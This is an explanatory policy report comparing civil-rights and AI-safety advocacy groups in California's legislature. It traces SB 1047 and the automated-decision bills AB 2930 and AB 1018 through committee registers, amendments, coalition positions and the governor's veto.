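# Civil-Rights and AI Safety Advocates in US State Legislatures: Where They Worked Together and Where They Did Not

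## The two groups of advocates, their bills, and how a legislature records positions

State legislatures write most of the binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, because Congress has passed no general law on the subject. Two groups of advocates press them to write more. Civil-rights advocates, also called algorithmic-justice groups, work on discrimination and unfair treatment by automated systems, with allies in labor unions and consumer organizations. They want rules for software that helps decide who gets a job, an apartment or a loan. Catastrophic-risk advocates, also called AI safety groups, want rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. They fear that such a model could help someone kill people on a large scale, or that humans could lose control of it.

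The two groups lobby the same legislators, often in the same months, and face many of the same industry opponents. Legislatures keep lists of who backed which bill, and these provide some evidence of whether the groups have helped or hindered each other. The lists are easy to misread, so it helps to know first who the advocates are and what they want.

### Civil-rights advocates

TechEquity, a California nonprofit founded in 2016, works on the tech industry's effects on housing and labor. According to TechEquity's *Who We Are*, it sets its policy positions by consulting community partners, expert advisers, staff and the people its issues affect, and gives its institutional funders no say. One of those funders, the MacArthur Foundation, gave it $19,000 for a December 2023 summit on AI policy in California.

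The Greenlining Institute is older and much broader. It grew out of a 1970s coalition that now has more than 50 members, including churches, community newspapers, a legal-aid organization and Black, Latino and Asian business associations. The institute's annual report, *Turning Our Vision into Community-Built Solutions* (2025), gives its 2024 revenue as $14.7 million, about $8.8 million of it from grants and contributions. Its donors include the Hewlett and Kresge foundations, as well as Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and LinkedIn. The institute criticizes lenders even though banks help fund it. Its *Comment Letter || AB 1018, The Automated Decisions Safety Act* supports California's main automated-decision bill of 2025, and the first harm it lists is mortgage algorithms that turn down Black applicants more often than white ones.

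AI is one of many issues for Equal Rights Advocates, a legal organization that works on women's rights. It chairs a network of 70 California nonprofits, and the 2026 program it announced covers bias in AI hiring tools alongside bereavement leave, abortion access and food benefits (Equal Rights Advocates, 2026). The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights that supported AB 1018 is the San Francisco Bay Area organization, not the national body of the same name.

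All four signed a joint letter to the California Assembly in April 2025, EPIC's *[Support] AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), as did the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. The letter sets out what this side wants from a law. Developers should test a decision system for discrimination before anyone uses it on the public, and an independent third party should verify the tests. People should learn that such a system is helping to decide their case, get an explanation afterwards, and be able to opt out, correct wrong data and appeal.

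### Catastrophic-risk advocates

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It has 501(c)(4) status, which under US tax law lets a nonprofit lobby more freely than a charity and keep its donors' names private. It asks the public for donations and names no donors alongside the request. It uses the language of national security, calling for the US to keep its lead in AI, secure chips and computing power, and stop malicious use. Its four leading priorities do not include discrimination.

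The Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, wants safety standards for AI companies like those for airlines and drug makers. Its money comes largely from a gift by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and it takes nothing from governments or AI companies, according to the institute's *Finances*. Buterin has no role in its decisions, and he has since said that his gift does not mean he shares its current politics, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. Another donor, Jaan Tallinn, has a vote as one of its five directors. The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that it cares about present-day harm and gives addiction and psychological harm, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as examples, but does not mention biased lending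 or hiring.

Of the four safety groups, Encode has the best claim to roots in both civil-rights and AI safety advocacy. Sneha Revanur founded it at 15 as a youth organization, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with her. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2024) reported that the group, then called Encode Justice, had over 1,000 student members, and described it as a movement for "safe, equitable AI" with algorithmic bias among its first concerns. In 2026, Encode is a professional team of ten that warns of bioweapons, harm to children, eroded liberty and AI that escapes human control. The state laws it claims as wins are all about frontier models: California's SB 53, which it sponsored, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

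The Secure AI Project supports legislators of both parties who want protection from severe harm by advanced AI. It does not disclose its donors. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The source for these links is *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, a critical report on the groups by the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet.

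The safety groups have close ties. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to Encode, and the Future of Life Institute helps fund Encode. But the Heising-Simons Foundation, a California family foundation, supports both Encode and the civil-rights group Greenlining. Greenlining accepts corporate donations, while Encode's *Donate* rules out gifts from corporations and from executives of frontier AI companies, though it welcomes them from those companies' ordinary employees.

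A group's total budget is a poor guide to its strength in a statehouse. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, about four times the $11.3 million Greenlining spent in 2024. But more than half of the institute's spending went to grants, and Greenlining's also paid for work on climate, transport and home lending. Neither total separates out spending on lobbying over state AI bills.

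### Groups that can stand with either side

Civil-liberties groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and EFF, defend privacy, speech and due process. They often side with civil-rights advocates. In 2025 EFF joined dozens of labor and digital-rights groups in supporting California's SB 7, on automated decisions at work. But a group concerned mainly with speech or surveillance can judge an AI bill differently from one concerned mainly with discrimination, so it is safer to count civil-liberties and civil-rights groups separately.

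Labor, consumer and economic-justice groups are freer to support both kinds of bill. Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group, signed the AB 1018 letter. A year earlier, it had sponsored SB 1047, California's first big frontier bill, with Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. The consumer group Public Citizen also signed for AB 1018, and in September 2024 it had joined a safety group in asking the governor to sign SB 1047 (Center for AI Policy, *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047*, 2024). An organization that registers in favor of both a frontier bill and an automated-decision bill is a dual supporter.

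### The two kinds of bill

A frontier bill puts duties on the developers of the largest AI models because of the severe harm these models might cause. An automated-decision bill regulates software used in consequential decisions about people; Colorado's 2024 law is the best-known example. The table compares one California bill of each kind. It describes SB 1047 as the legislature passed it, based on Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), and AB 1018 as it stood in April 2025, based on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

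| | Frontier bill (SB 1047) | Automated-decision bill (AB 1018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of the largest AI models | Developers of decision software, and the businesses and agencies that use it |
| Which harm | Weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Discrimination; inaccurate or unreliable decisions |
| What trigger | Training cost above $100 million and a threshold of computing power | Use in a decision about work, housing, credit, health care and similar matters |
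| What duty | Written safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, assessment before release, yearly outside audit | Yearly testing, outside audits, notice, opt-out, correction, appeal |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, local prosecutors, Civil Rights Department, Labor Commissioner |

Later frontier laws add the developer's annual revenue as a trigger. Neither bill in the table gave individuals a private right of action, which would let them sue over a violation themselves.

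Each bill in both groups relies on testing, documents and outside auditors. AB 1018, for example, made some users of decision software pay for an impact assessment, a documented test of whether a system discriminates or causes other harm. The two groups of bills differ in which systems must be tested. In the early 2010s Amazon built an experimental hiring tool that was trained on ten years of mostly male résumés and marked women down. Training a tool like that costs far less than $100 million, so a frontier bill would not cover it. Frontier bills do cover frontier models, even before anyone has used them to make a decision.

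Not every account separates the two kinds of bill. New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California’s and Colorado’s AI Legislation* (2024) describes SB 1047 as imposing duties to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Kohler describes no such duty and contrasts the bill with state efforts against discrimination, which better fits the harms SB 1047 lists. As written, then, the two kinds of bill barely overlap, and a legislature could pass both without contradiction. Any rivalry between their backers must have another source, such as limited time or political capital.

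### How a bill moves and where advocates act

Procedures differ in detail between states, but California's is broadly typical. A legislator, called the author, introduces the bill, often with a sponsor, which is an outside group that proposes the idea, helps with the text and organizes support. Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California and TechEquity sponsored AB 1018 and publicly backed it from its launch in February 2025, as the California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *Legislation to be Introduced to Protect Californians from AI-Driven Discrimination* (2025) shows.

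Bills next go to policy committees, where staff write an analysis, advocates send letters and testify, and serious bargaining over amendments begins. AB 1018 went first to the Assembly's privacy committee, whose chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was also the bill's author. Bills that cost the state money then go to a fiscal committee, and many stop there. CapitolTrack, a bill-tracking service, counted 337 that missed the May 2025 deadline for leaving the first house's fiscal committees. Analyses by the Senate Appropriations Committee don't list supporters or opponents, so this stage can leave little public record of who pushed for what.

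AB 1018 passed the Assembly 50 to 16 in June 2025, with 13 members not voting. Passage takes 41 of the 80 seats, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A bill that passes one house goes through the same steps in the other. An author who lacks the votes near the end can move a bill to the inactive file, where it sits without a vote and can be revived later in the two-year session. If both houses agree on a text, the governor signs or vetoes it. Advocates write to the governor at that point, but their letters, such as Public Citizen's appeal for SB 1047, do not appear on any committee list.

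### Reading a register of positions

A California policy committee's analysis usually ends with a register of positions, which lists the organizations for and against the bill. Each entry comes from a letter that an advocate uploads to the Legislature's online portal after selecting the bill, the client and a "stance." The California Senate's *Position Letter Portal* also has a procedure for filing on behalf of several organizations at once. An entry is therefore good evidence that an organization put its name to a position by a certain date, but weak evidence of nearly everything else people want to know.

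A group's absence from a bill's register is not evidence that it opposes the policy. EFF appears on neither side of the September 2025 register for AB 1018 in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025), although it backed SB 7, a bill on much the same subject, that year. A missing group may have lacked staff, left the bill to an ally, objected but chosen not to say so, or sent its letter late. Under the Senate Elections & Constitutional Amendments Committee's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters*, for example, letters are due by 3 p.m. on the Thursday before a hearing, and later ones may not appear.

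Legislative records can also omit the conditions attached to a position. A group that takes a "support if amended" position withholds support until the bill's author makes stated changes. The Senate Human Services Committee leaves all such letters out of its analyses, as do the rules in the California Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition*. These are not the committees that handle most AI bills, but practice clearly varies. In April 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee gave "oppose unless amended" its own heading. Two groups under that heading, the Advanced Medical Technology Association and America's Physician Groups, are listed simply as opponents in the Senate's September register. They may have hardened their positions, or they may not have changed them, since the Senate list had no heading for conditional positions.

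Registers can also lag behind a bill's text. The Senate amended AB 1018 on September 5, 2025, narrowing it and exempting generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Staff verified the register three days later. But in the opposing argument they quoted, credit unions and other lenders still objected to an opt-out that was no longer in staff's own summary of the bill, and the supporting argument repeated the April letter. The California Assembly's *Position Letters* leaves it to organizations to send an updated letter when their position changes. Three supporters from April, including the Orange County Employees Association, were no longer listed in September, with no reason given.

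Effort is the hardest thing to recover from these records. Of the 54 supporters in the April register, 48 had signed the same joint letter. The register labels SEIU California and TechEquity as co-sponsors, but it doesn't distinguish other groups that lobbied for weeks from those that only agreed to an email. Testimony is a better sign of effort because someone has to show up. CalMatters' *TechEquity Collaborative*, an entry in the news organization's legislative database, lists TechEquity's positions on 64 bills and 27 records of lobbyists testifying for the group. The entry combines eight versions of the group's name, including "Techeqiuty Action," so a search for dual supporters by name alone will miss some.

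The letters would settle many of these doubts, since they can give reasons and conditions. They are public records, but CalMatters (2026) spent more than a year seeking better access and reported that even Capitol insiders have trouble getting them. In February 2026, Bauer-Kahan and a Republican colleague, Greg Wallis, each introduced a bill to put the letters online. One proposal, according to the California Policy Center's *AB 2063*, would begin with the 2027–28 session, so it would not cover the letters on SB 1047 and AB 1018.

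## California's SB 1047, 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Committee staff published lists of supporters and opponents in April, June and July, which show who joined the safety groups behind the bill, roughly when, and in some cases why.

### What the bill required

The bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps) and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June, put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power behind any model of the day. A company that retrained someone else's covered model also took on the bill's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

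These duties were meant to prevent "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered crimes on the same scale by a model acting with little human supervision, and other grave harms to public safety of similar severity.

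The final version of SB 1047 required developers to have a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol in place before they began training a covered model (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). They could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Developers also had to undergo yearly outside audits starting in 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general, who could sue over violations. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

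### Clauses with wider appeal

Several clauses gave people a reason to support the bill even if they doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe. The best known would have created CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. Wiener wanted it to let researchers, start-ups and community groups help build large AI systems, which few of them could afford to do at commercial rates. Early versions of the bill would also have required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices, and barred unlawful discrimination in pricing or access. That clause would have protected small companies from getting worse terms than their larger rivals, and did not address bias in hiring or lending.

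Economic Security California Action cited competition as its reason for co-sponsoring a bill about bioweapons and cyberattacks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the first hearing, includes the group's argument. The group wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to both cloud computing and large models and also own businesses that buy and sell those services, so they can favor some competitors over others. An economic-justice group could want the bill's pricing rules and CalCompute for that reason alone.

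The Latino Community Foundation made a similar argument. In its letter, the foundation praised CalCompute and the pricing rules, and warned that Latino-led nonprofits and small businesses would fall behind if a few corporations controlled AI. It mentioned safety only briefly, as "sensible guidelines for developers."

The whistleblower clauses drew on ordinary labor law. Employees and contractors could report violations or unreasonable risks to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and developers could not punish them for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and publicly criticized it, cited these protections as one reason he supported the bill, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet.

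Opponents mostly did not contest the whistleblower and CalCompute clauses. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their long letters to lawmakers and focused on the testing and safety duties. The Chamber of Progress, a tech trade group, called the threats the bill addressed imaginary but praised CalCompute. The clauses brought in allies but did not make the rest of the bill any easier to pass.

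Amendments also scaled back CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. The April version required the Department of Technology to commission consultants and create the cluster. The final version required a consortium to write a framework for it by January 2026, and only if the Legislature funded the work. Groups that had joined because they wanted public computing ended up supporting a bill that required only a plan for it.

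### Who registered, and when

The three registers show support growing slowly and opposition growing fast.

| | Senate Judiciary, April 2 | Assembly privacy committee, June 18 | Assembly Judiciary, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations in support | 41 | 39 | 47 |
| Supporters from outside AI and tech | Economic Security, a council of iron workers' unions, Indivisible CA StateStrong | Adds SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University | Adds TechEquity and Consumer Watchdog |
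| Support if amended | None listed | EFF, Oakland Privacy | Adds the American Economic Liberties Project |
| Organizations opposed, including "oppose unless amended" | 9 | 21 | More than 170 |

The April supporters were mostly AI safety organizations, start-ups and investors. Staff described them as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations," though the iron workers' council was the only labor body on the list. No established civil-rights organization was on it. The safety groups had a network of small companies and research outfits willing to sign, many of which later signed one joint letter. The opposition grew in a similar way, as the July list includes dozens of start-ups that Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains new tech firms, had represented in a single letter.

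The drop from 41 supporters to 39 is almost certainly clerical. Five names, including the Future of Life Institute and the iron workers, disappeared in June and returned in July. EFF is also missing from the April list. It had written to that committee a week before the hearing, but the register had headings only for support and opposition.

SEIU California and TechEquity matter most among the later supporters of SB 1047 because both went on to sponsor AB 1018. They are more committed to the civil-rights side than most dual supporters. The registers do not record why they backed SB 1047, but TechEquity's published principles may explain its support. They put the burden on developers and vendors to show that their tools cause no harm, and SB 1047 applied that idea to catastrophic harm. The principles also call for action against concentrated power in the tech industry.

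Other civil-rights advocates took no recorded position on SB 1047. The Greenlining Institute, Equal Rights Advocates and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area, all of which supported AB 1018 a year later, are not listed on either side in April, June or July. Neither are the ACLU or the national civil-rights organizations. No established civil-rights group registered opposition to the bill. Groups that work on problems such as mortgage denials may have had no reason to take a view on models that did not yet exist.

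The Assembly privacy committee helped the bill more than any of these groups did. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had the most obvious reason to resent SB 1047, since it competed for legislators' attention with AB 2930, her automated-decision bill that year. But her committee strengthened SB 1047 by removing an exemption that let developers certify in advance that their own models were harmless, and by making outside audits compulsory. Staff called the remaining duties "not onerous" and the minimum that Californians should expect. Their analysis quoted TechEquity's principles and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination and privacy, as well as open letters about human extinction.

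The committee approved the bill 8–0. Bauer-Kahan also voted for it on the Assembly floor, as the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows.

### EFF's letter of March 26

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter *S.B. 1047* (2024) asked Wiener to drop nearly everything in the bill except CalCompute. That amendment would have ended SB 1047 as a frontier bill, so EFF was not a near-supporter, even though the register lists its position as "support if amended."

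Much of the letter was about vague drafting. The bill required developers to report "safety incidents," which included a model engaging on its own in a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior," unless a user had requested the behavior. It defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior." EFF also asked who would judge whether an unlisted threat was as severe as the listed ones, and by what measure. It feared that only the richest companies could work out how to comply.

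By June, amendments had removed the undefined phrases and required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. But in July the bill still contained the exception for behavior a user had requested and the catch-all clause for other grave harms.

EFF also objected to punishing developers for failed predictions. The spring text required a developer to determine before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify under penalty of perjury any finding that it could. EFF described this as a criminal penalty for getting the future wrong. That was somewhat overstated, since perjury normally requires a knowing falsehood, and the bill excused good-faith errors that the developer reported within 30 days. EFF answered that problems might take more than 30 days to appear.

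The Legislature conceded completely on this point. The June amendments removed the advance finding, and in August legislators replaced the remaining sworn certificate with an ordinary statement of compliance to the attorney general.

A more basic objection than the one about penalties was that nobody can make a model safe in isolation. EFF borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The malicious part of a phishing email is the web page or attachment it points to, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails. Legislators responded to arguments like this by excluding harms that relied on publicly available information, and some harms to which the model had not materially contributed. But the bill still held developers responsible for assessing what other people might do with their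 models, and no frontier bill could drop that requirement entirely.

EFF objected on privacy grounds to the bill's rules for companies that rent out computing clusters. The bill would have required these companies to collect the identity, payment details and internet addresses of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and give them to the state on request. EFF found no clear limits on when officials could demand the records or order a shutdown, and worried about government control over lawful uses of AI.

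The customer checks stayed in the bill to the end. The proposed Frontier Model Division, one of two state bodies entitled to the records, was dropped in August, but the attorney general was still entitled to them. EFF had less help from its natural allies on this issue than on any other. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group that also registered as "support if amended," wanted the customer checks made stronger.

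EFF made the diversion claim in one sentence of the letter, writing that focusing on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us." It gave no example of a bill or hearing that had lost out, and no amendment could have answered the objection. EFF's own remedy, reducing the bill to a public computing cluster, would not have answered it either, because it would have done nothing about biased hiring software. The sentence therefore reads better as a reason for cutting SB 1047 down than as a plan for helping the people whom present systems harm.

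The request to keep only CalCompute failed, and the final text committed no money to the cluster. EFF had asked the state to fund the project in full so that it would not depend on the companies it was supposed to compete with.

### What the other conditional supporters wanted

By July, EFF had added to its demands, which now included strong whistleblower protections and a private right of action, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces. The American Economic Liberties Project and Oakland Privacy, a local anti-surveillance group, also asked for a private right of action. The Legislature expanded the bill's whistleblower clauses but did not include a private right of action, so people harmed by a covered model would still have had to rely on the attorney general.

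Otherwise the conditions conflicted. EFF thought the duties on developers were too harsh and too vague, while Oakland Privacy thought they were too easy to escape and wanted independent experts to review any finding that a model was safe. Wiener could not have satisfied both. According to the committee's summary, none of the three groups asked for a test for discrimination or a duty to tell people when AI was making a decision about them. These analyses contain no record of anyone trying to trade support for SB 1047 in return for such protections.

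The conditional supporters and the Future of Life Institute, a leading safety group, wanted much the same thing on two matters. The institute had written in April that tech companies "should not be grading their own homework," and asked for audits by the state or by accredited outsiders. The June amendments required outside audits, which also met most of Oakland Privacy's concern. Like EFF and the American Economic Liberties Project, the institute warned that private donations to CalCompute could give large tech companies influence over it. Nothing suggests that these groups coordinated their letters, and their shared distrust of the companies was enough to produce similar requests.

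EFF cannot be credited with every change that matched its letter, because the bill's business opponents also objected to vague terms and criminal liability. Anthropic, a large AI developer that the bill would probably have covered, also had complaints. After the summer's amendments, it judged that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* reported that legislators had made changes in direct response to the company. Anthropic therefore had more visible influence on the final text than any civil-liberties group.

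### The late endorsements

Once the bill was on Newsom's desk, it gained supporters who had not appeared on any earlier list. In September 2024, The Verge obtained letters to the governor from three of them: SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, with about 160,000 members; the National Organization for Women (NOW), the largest feminist organization in the country, with around 500,000; and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California.

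SAG-AFTRA's members had gone on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of actors, and the union's letter supporting SB 1047 described how people had stolen members' likenesses and put them in fake pornography. The bill would not have addressed either problem. A separate bill awaiting Newsom's signature, which the union also endorsed, dealt with digital replicas. The union still argued that lawmakers had to protect its members and the public, and called SB 1047 "a measured first step."

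NOW's president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers AI experts warned of would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. Civil-rights advocates make a similar argument about lending software, but Nunes had less evidence because the catastrophic harm had not happened and nobody could measure who would bear it. She also told The Verge, more practically, that she saw the bill as part of a larger effort to hold big tech companies accountable. Fund Her compared AI to social media, where it thought regulation had come too late to protect children.

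Consumer Watchdog, which had registered its support by July, also drew the comparison with social media. It argued that nobody had made companies like Facebook show that their products were safe, and that this had disrupted elections and damaged people's mental health. But in a later survey of the bills before the governor, it introduced SB 1047 as a "tough call."

These endorsements show that groups with present-day concerns could support a frontier bill without giving up their own bills. They are weaker evidence that these groups worked with AI safety advocates. A letter to the governor takes little effort, and by September the bill's text was final. None of the three groups had used its support to get a clause on deepfakes or discrimination into SB 1047.

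Both sides were politically mixed in the final weeks, which also does not fit a contest between civil rights and AI safety. The bill's supporters included Elon Musk, labor unions and social-justice groups. Its opponents included Nancy Pelosi; Ro Khanna, a progressive congressman from Silicon Valley; and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who supported Donald Trump.

### The votes and the veto

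The Senate passed SB 1047 on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though legislators had softened the bill since May, which suggests that the industry's summer campaign had some effect.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he focused on which models it covered, a point that *California Dreamin* (2024), a note on the bill by the law firm Foley & Lardner, also highlights. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it didn't consider whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so strict rules could apply to a large model doing something trivial.

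The complaint about smaller models concerned catastrophic risk, and it had some merit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already noted that models below the threshold might eventually cause critical harm. Its amendments let regulators change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million training-cost threshold. A dangerous model that cost less than that to train would have stayed outside the law until the Legislature acted.

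Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings sounds much more like civil-rights advocacy. Automated-decision bills take the approach he described, imposing duties that depend on how people use the software. EFF had also complained that SB 1047 neglected harms already occurring.

But business groups had been making the same argument for months. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly privacy committee that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications." BSA, a software industry association, asked legislators to focus on dangerous uses, and its examples were autonomous weapons, large-scale surveillance and critical infrastructure, not hiring or lending. SEIU California and TechEquity wanted rules for high-risk decisions and also supported SB 1047.

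The test also fits this bill poorly, because the setting matters much less for the harms in SB 1047 than for discrimination. It matters a great deal for discrimination, since a biased model does its damage when an employer or a lender relies on it. Homework help is a low-risk setting for a general-purpose chatbot, but that does not reduce the danger if the chatbot can also give competent instructions for making a biological weapon. Wiener's bill regulated the model because its supporters thought the risk lay there.

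Newsom's objection resembled a civil-rights argument, but its closest match in the record is the business case against the bill. His motives are harder to establish. The best test would have been an automated-decision bill on his desk in the same month, but AB 2930 failed in the Legislature. His later actions are evidence against reading the objection as a matter of principle. He convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and a year later he signed SB 53, which again singles out large developers and the scale of their models, regardless of how the models are used.

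## California's automated-decision bills AB 2930 and AB 1018, 2024 to 2026

While Scott Wiener was taking SB 1047 through the Legislature, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was trying to regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. She introduced AB 331 in 2023, AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025. The Assembly passed the last two with 50 votes each, but neither has a recorded Senate floor vote. The main purpose of all three bills had been to require testing software for discrimination, but by August 2026 AB 1018 no longer required it.

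Civil-rights advocates negotiated the text of these bills and then supported them, though two leading civil-liberties groups opposed AB 2930. The catastrophic-risk groups behind SB 1047 took no recorded position.

### What AB 2930 required

AB 331, which failed in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, would have let individuals sue a business that used decision software in violation of the bill's rules. AB 2930 dropped this private right of action and left enforcement to public officials, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing.

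According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), the July 2024 version of the bill covered AI tools that made important decisions about someone's housing, work, education, finances or government benefits, among other things. It also covered tools that were a "substantial factor" in such a decision, meaning they could change the outcome.

Developers had to complete an impact assessment before offering a tool to customers, and repeat it every year. The assessment had to describe the tool's purpose and the data it used, explain how the developer had checked that the tool worked, and analyze the risk of unlawful discrimination. If the assessment showed a reasonable risk of discrimination, the developer could not release the tool until it had dealt with the problem. Businesses and local agencies that used such tools had similar duties. Those with fewer than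 55 employees were exempt from testing unless their tools had affected at least 1,000 people in the previous year.

### A rejected rental applicant

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment owned by a company with 200 employees. The company runs her details through tenant-screening software, sees a low score and turns her down.

Under AB 2930, the software's developer would already have had to assess whether it disadvantaged applicants because of race, disability or another protected characteristic. The landlord could have relied on that assessment if they had the developer's documentation, used the software as intended and had not substantially modified it.

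Before scoring her, the landlord would have had to tell her that it was using the software, which personal characteristics the software measured, and how they would contribute to the decision. It would also have had to give her a summary of the latest impact assessment and tell her how to ask for a different process. But she could have insisted on a different process only if the score alone decided her case and an alternative was technically feasible. If a leasing agent also weighed other factors, she would have had no right to avoid the software.

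After rejecting her, the landlord would have had to explain the main factors behind the decision and the software's role in it. If the explanation showed that the software had counted the eviction of someone else with her name, she could have had the record corrected. But AB 2930 included no right to appeal, so the landlord would not have had to reconsider her application.

If the landlord had ignored these duties, the applicant could not have sued under the bill, but she could have complained to the state's Civil Rights Department. The department, the attorney general or a local prosecutor could have taken the landlord to court after giving it 45 days to fix the violation. The court could have imposed a penalty of $25,000 per violation, but only for violations involving discrimination. The California Privacy Protection Agency could separately have fined the landlord up to $10,000 per violation.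 The bill did not provide compensation for the applicant, who would have had to seek it under existing discrimination law.

### From "support if amended" to support

At its first hearing, on April 16, 2024, AB 2930 had only three registered supporters: Microsoft, the human-resources software company Workday, and the advocacy group Secure Justice. Microsoft, which was lobbying against SB 1047's safety duties that year, wrote that AI rules should center on "the highest risk applications."

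TechEquity, the Greenlining Institute, Equal Rights Advocates, Consumer Reports and SEIU California all registered as "support if amended." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized five requests from their coalition:

- The bill should cover software even when a human simply approves whatever it recommends.
- Workers and consumers should get better notices and explanations.
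- Independent auditors should carry out the impact assessments, which should cover all forms of discrimination.
- Enforcement should be stronger, and the bill should not weaken existing laws.
- The bill should leave out the management of people already in a job, because other laws apply there and the harms go well beyond discrimination.

Bauer-Kahan offered amendments on three of these points: human approval, notices and enforcement. The original bill covered only tools that were a "controlling factor" in a decision. She changed this to "substantial factor," which made it harder for a business to avoid the law by having an employee sign off on the software's choice.

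By July the bill also included the right to an explanation and the right to correct wrong data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said recent changes had brought a number of groups into full support, although the bill still did not require independent auditors, as they had wanted. The bill also still covered the management of existing workers, so the California Nurses Association continued to withhold its support. SEIU California was no longer on the register. It may have shared the nurses' objection, but staff did not explain its absence.

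By July, the bill's two corporate supporters, Microsoft and Workday, had also disappeared from the list of supporters, though neither had joined the opponents. The bill gained a civil-rights coalition during the same months. But some of the amendments favored business. After companies complained that "unjustified" differences in treatment was too vague a standard, Bauer-Kahan replaced it with "unlawful discrimination." She also made the impact assessments that companies gave the state exempt from public-records requests.

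### The register of July 2024

The July register lists 13 organizations in support. Besides TechEquity, Greenlining, Consumer Reports and Equal Rights Advocates, they include Legal Aid at Work, the California Employment Lawyers Association and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. Economic Security California Action, which was co-sponsoring SB 1047 at the time, also supported the bill.

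The 26 opponents were mostly banks, insurers, hospitals and their trade associations. They asked for exemptions, arguing that other laws already regulated their industries. The Consumer Technology Association objected that the bill required impact assessments even for tools that posed no significant risk.

Google made a more legal argument. It wanted software held to the same standard of discrimination as human decision-makers, and asked for the word "unlawful" in the definition. The June version of the bill already included the word, but Google also objected to creating a new way of enforcing the law and remained listed as an opponent.

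The list also included two civil-liberties groups, ACLU California Action and EFF, whose presence beside Google and the mortgage bankers is easy to misinterpret.

### Why EFF and the ACLU opposed the bill

In a letter that Assembly staff quoted in April, EFF called AB 2930 "a one-size-fits all solution" to a problem too complex for a single set of standards. EFF accepted that some general principles might apply to all automated decisions, but argued that how to apply them depended heavily on context.

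EFF's argument overlaps with the business case, since the California Chamber of Commerce also complained that the bill covered every industry. But the Chamber wanted fewer duties, while EFF's argument suggests it wanted separate rules for different settings. EFF's later choices support that interpretation: it backed SB 7, a 2025 bill limited to the workplace, and celebrated when a similar bill became law in 2026. It took no recorded position on AB 1018, which again covered many kinds of decisions.

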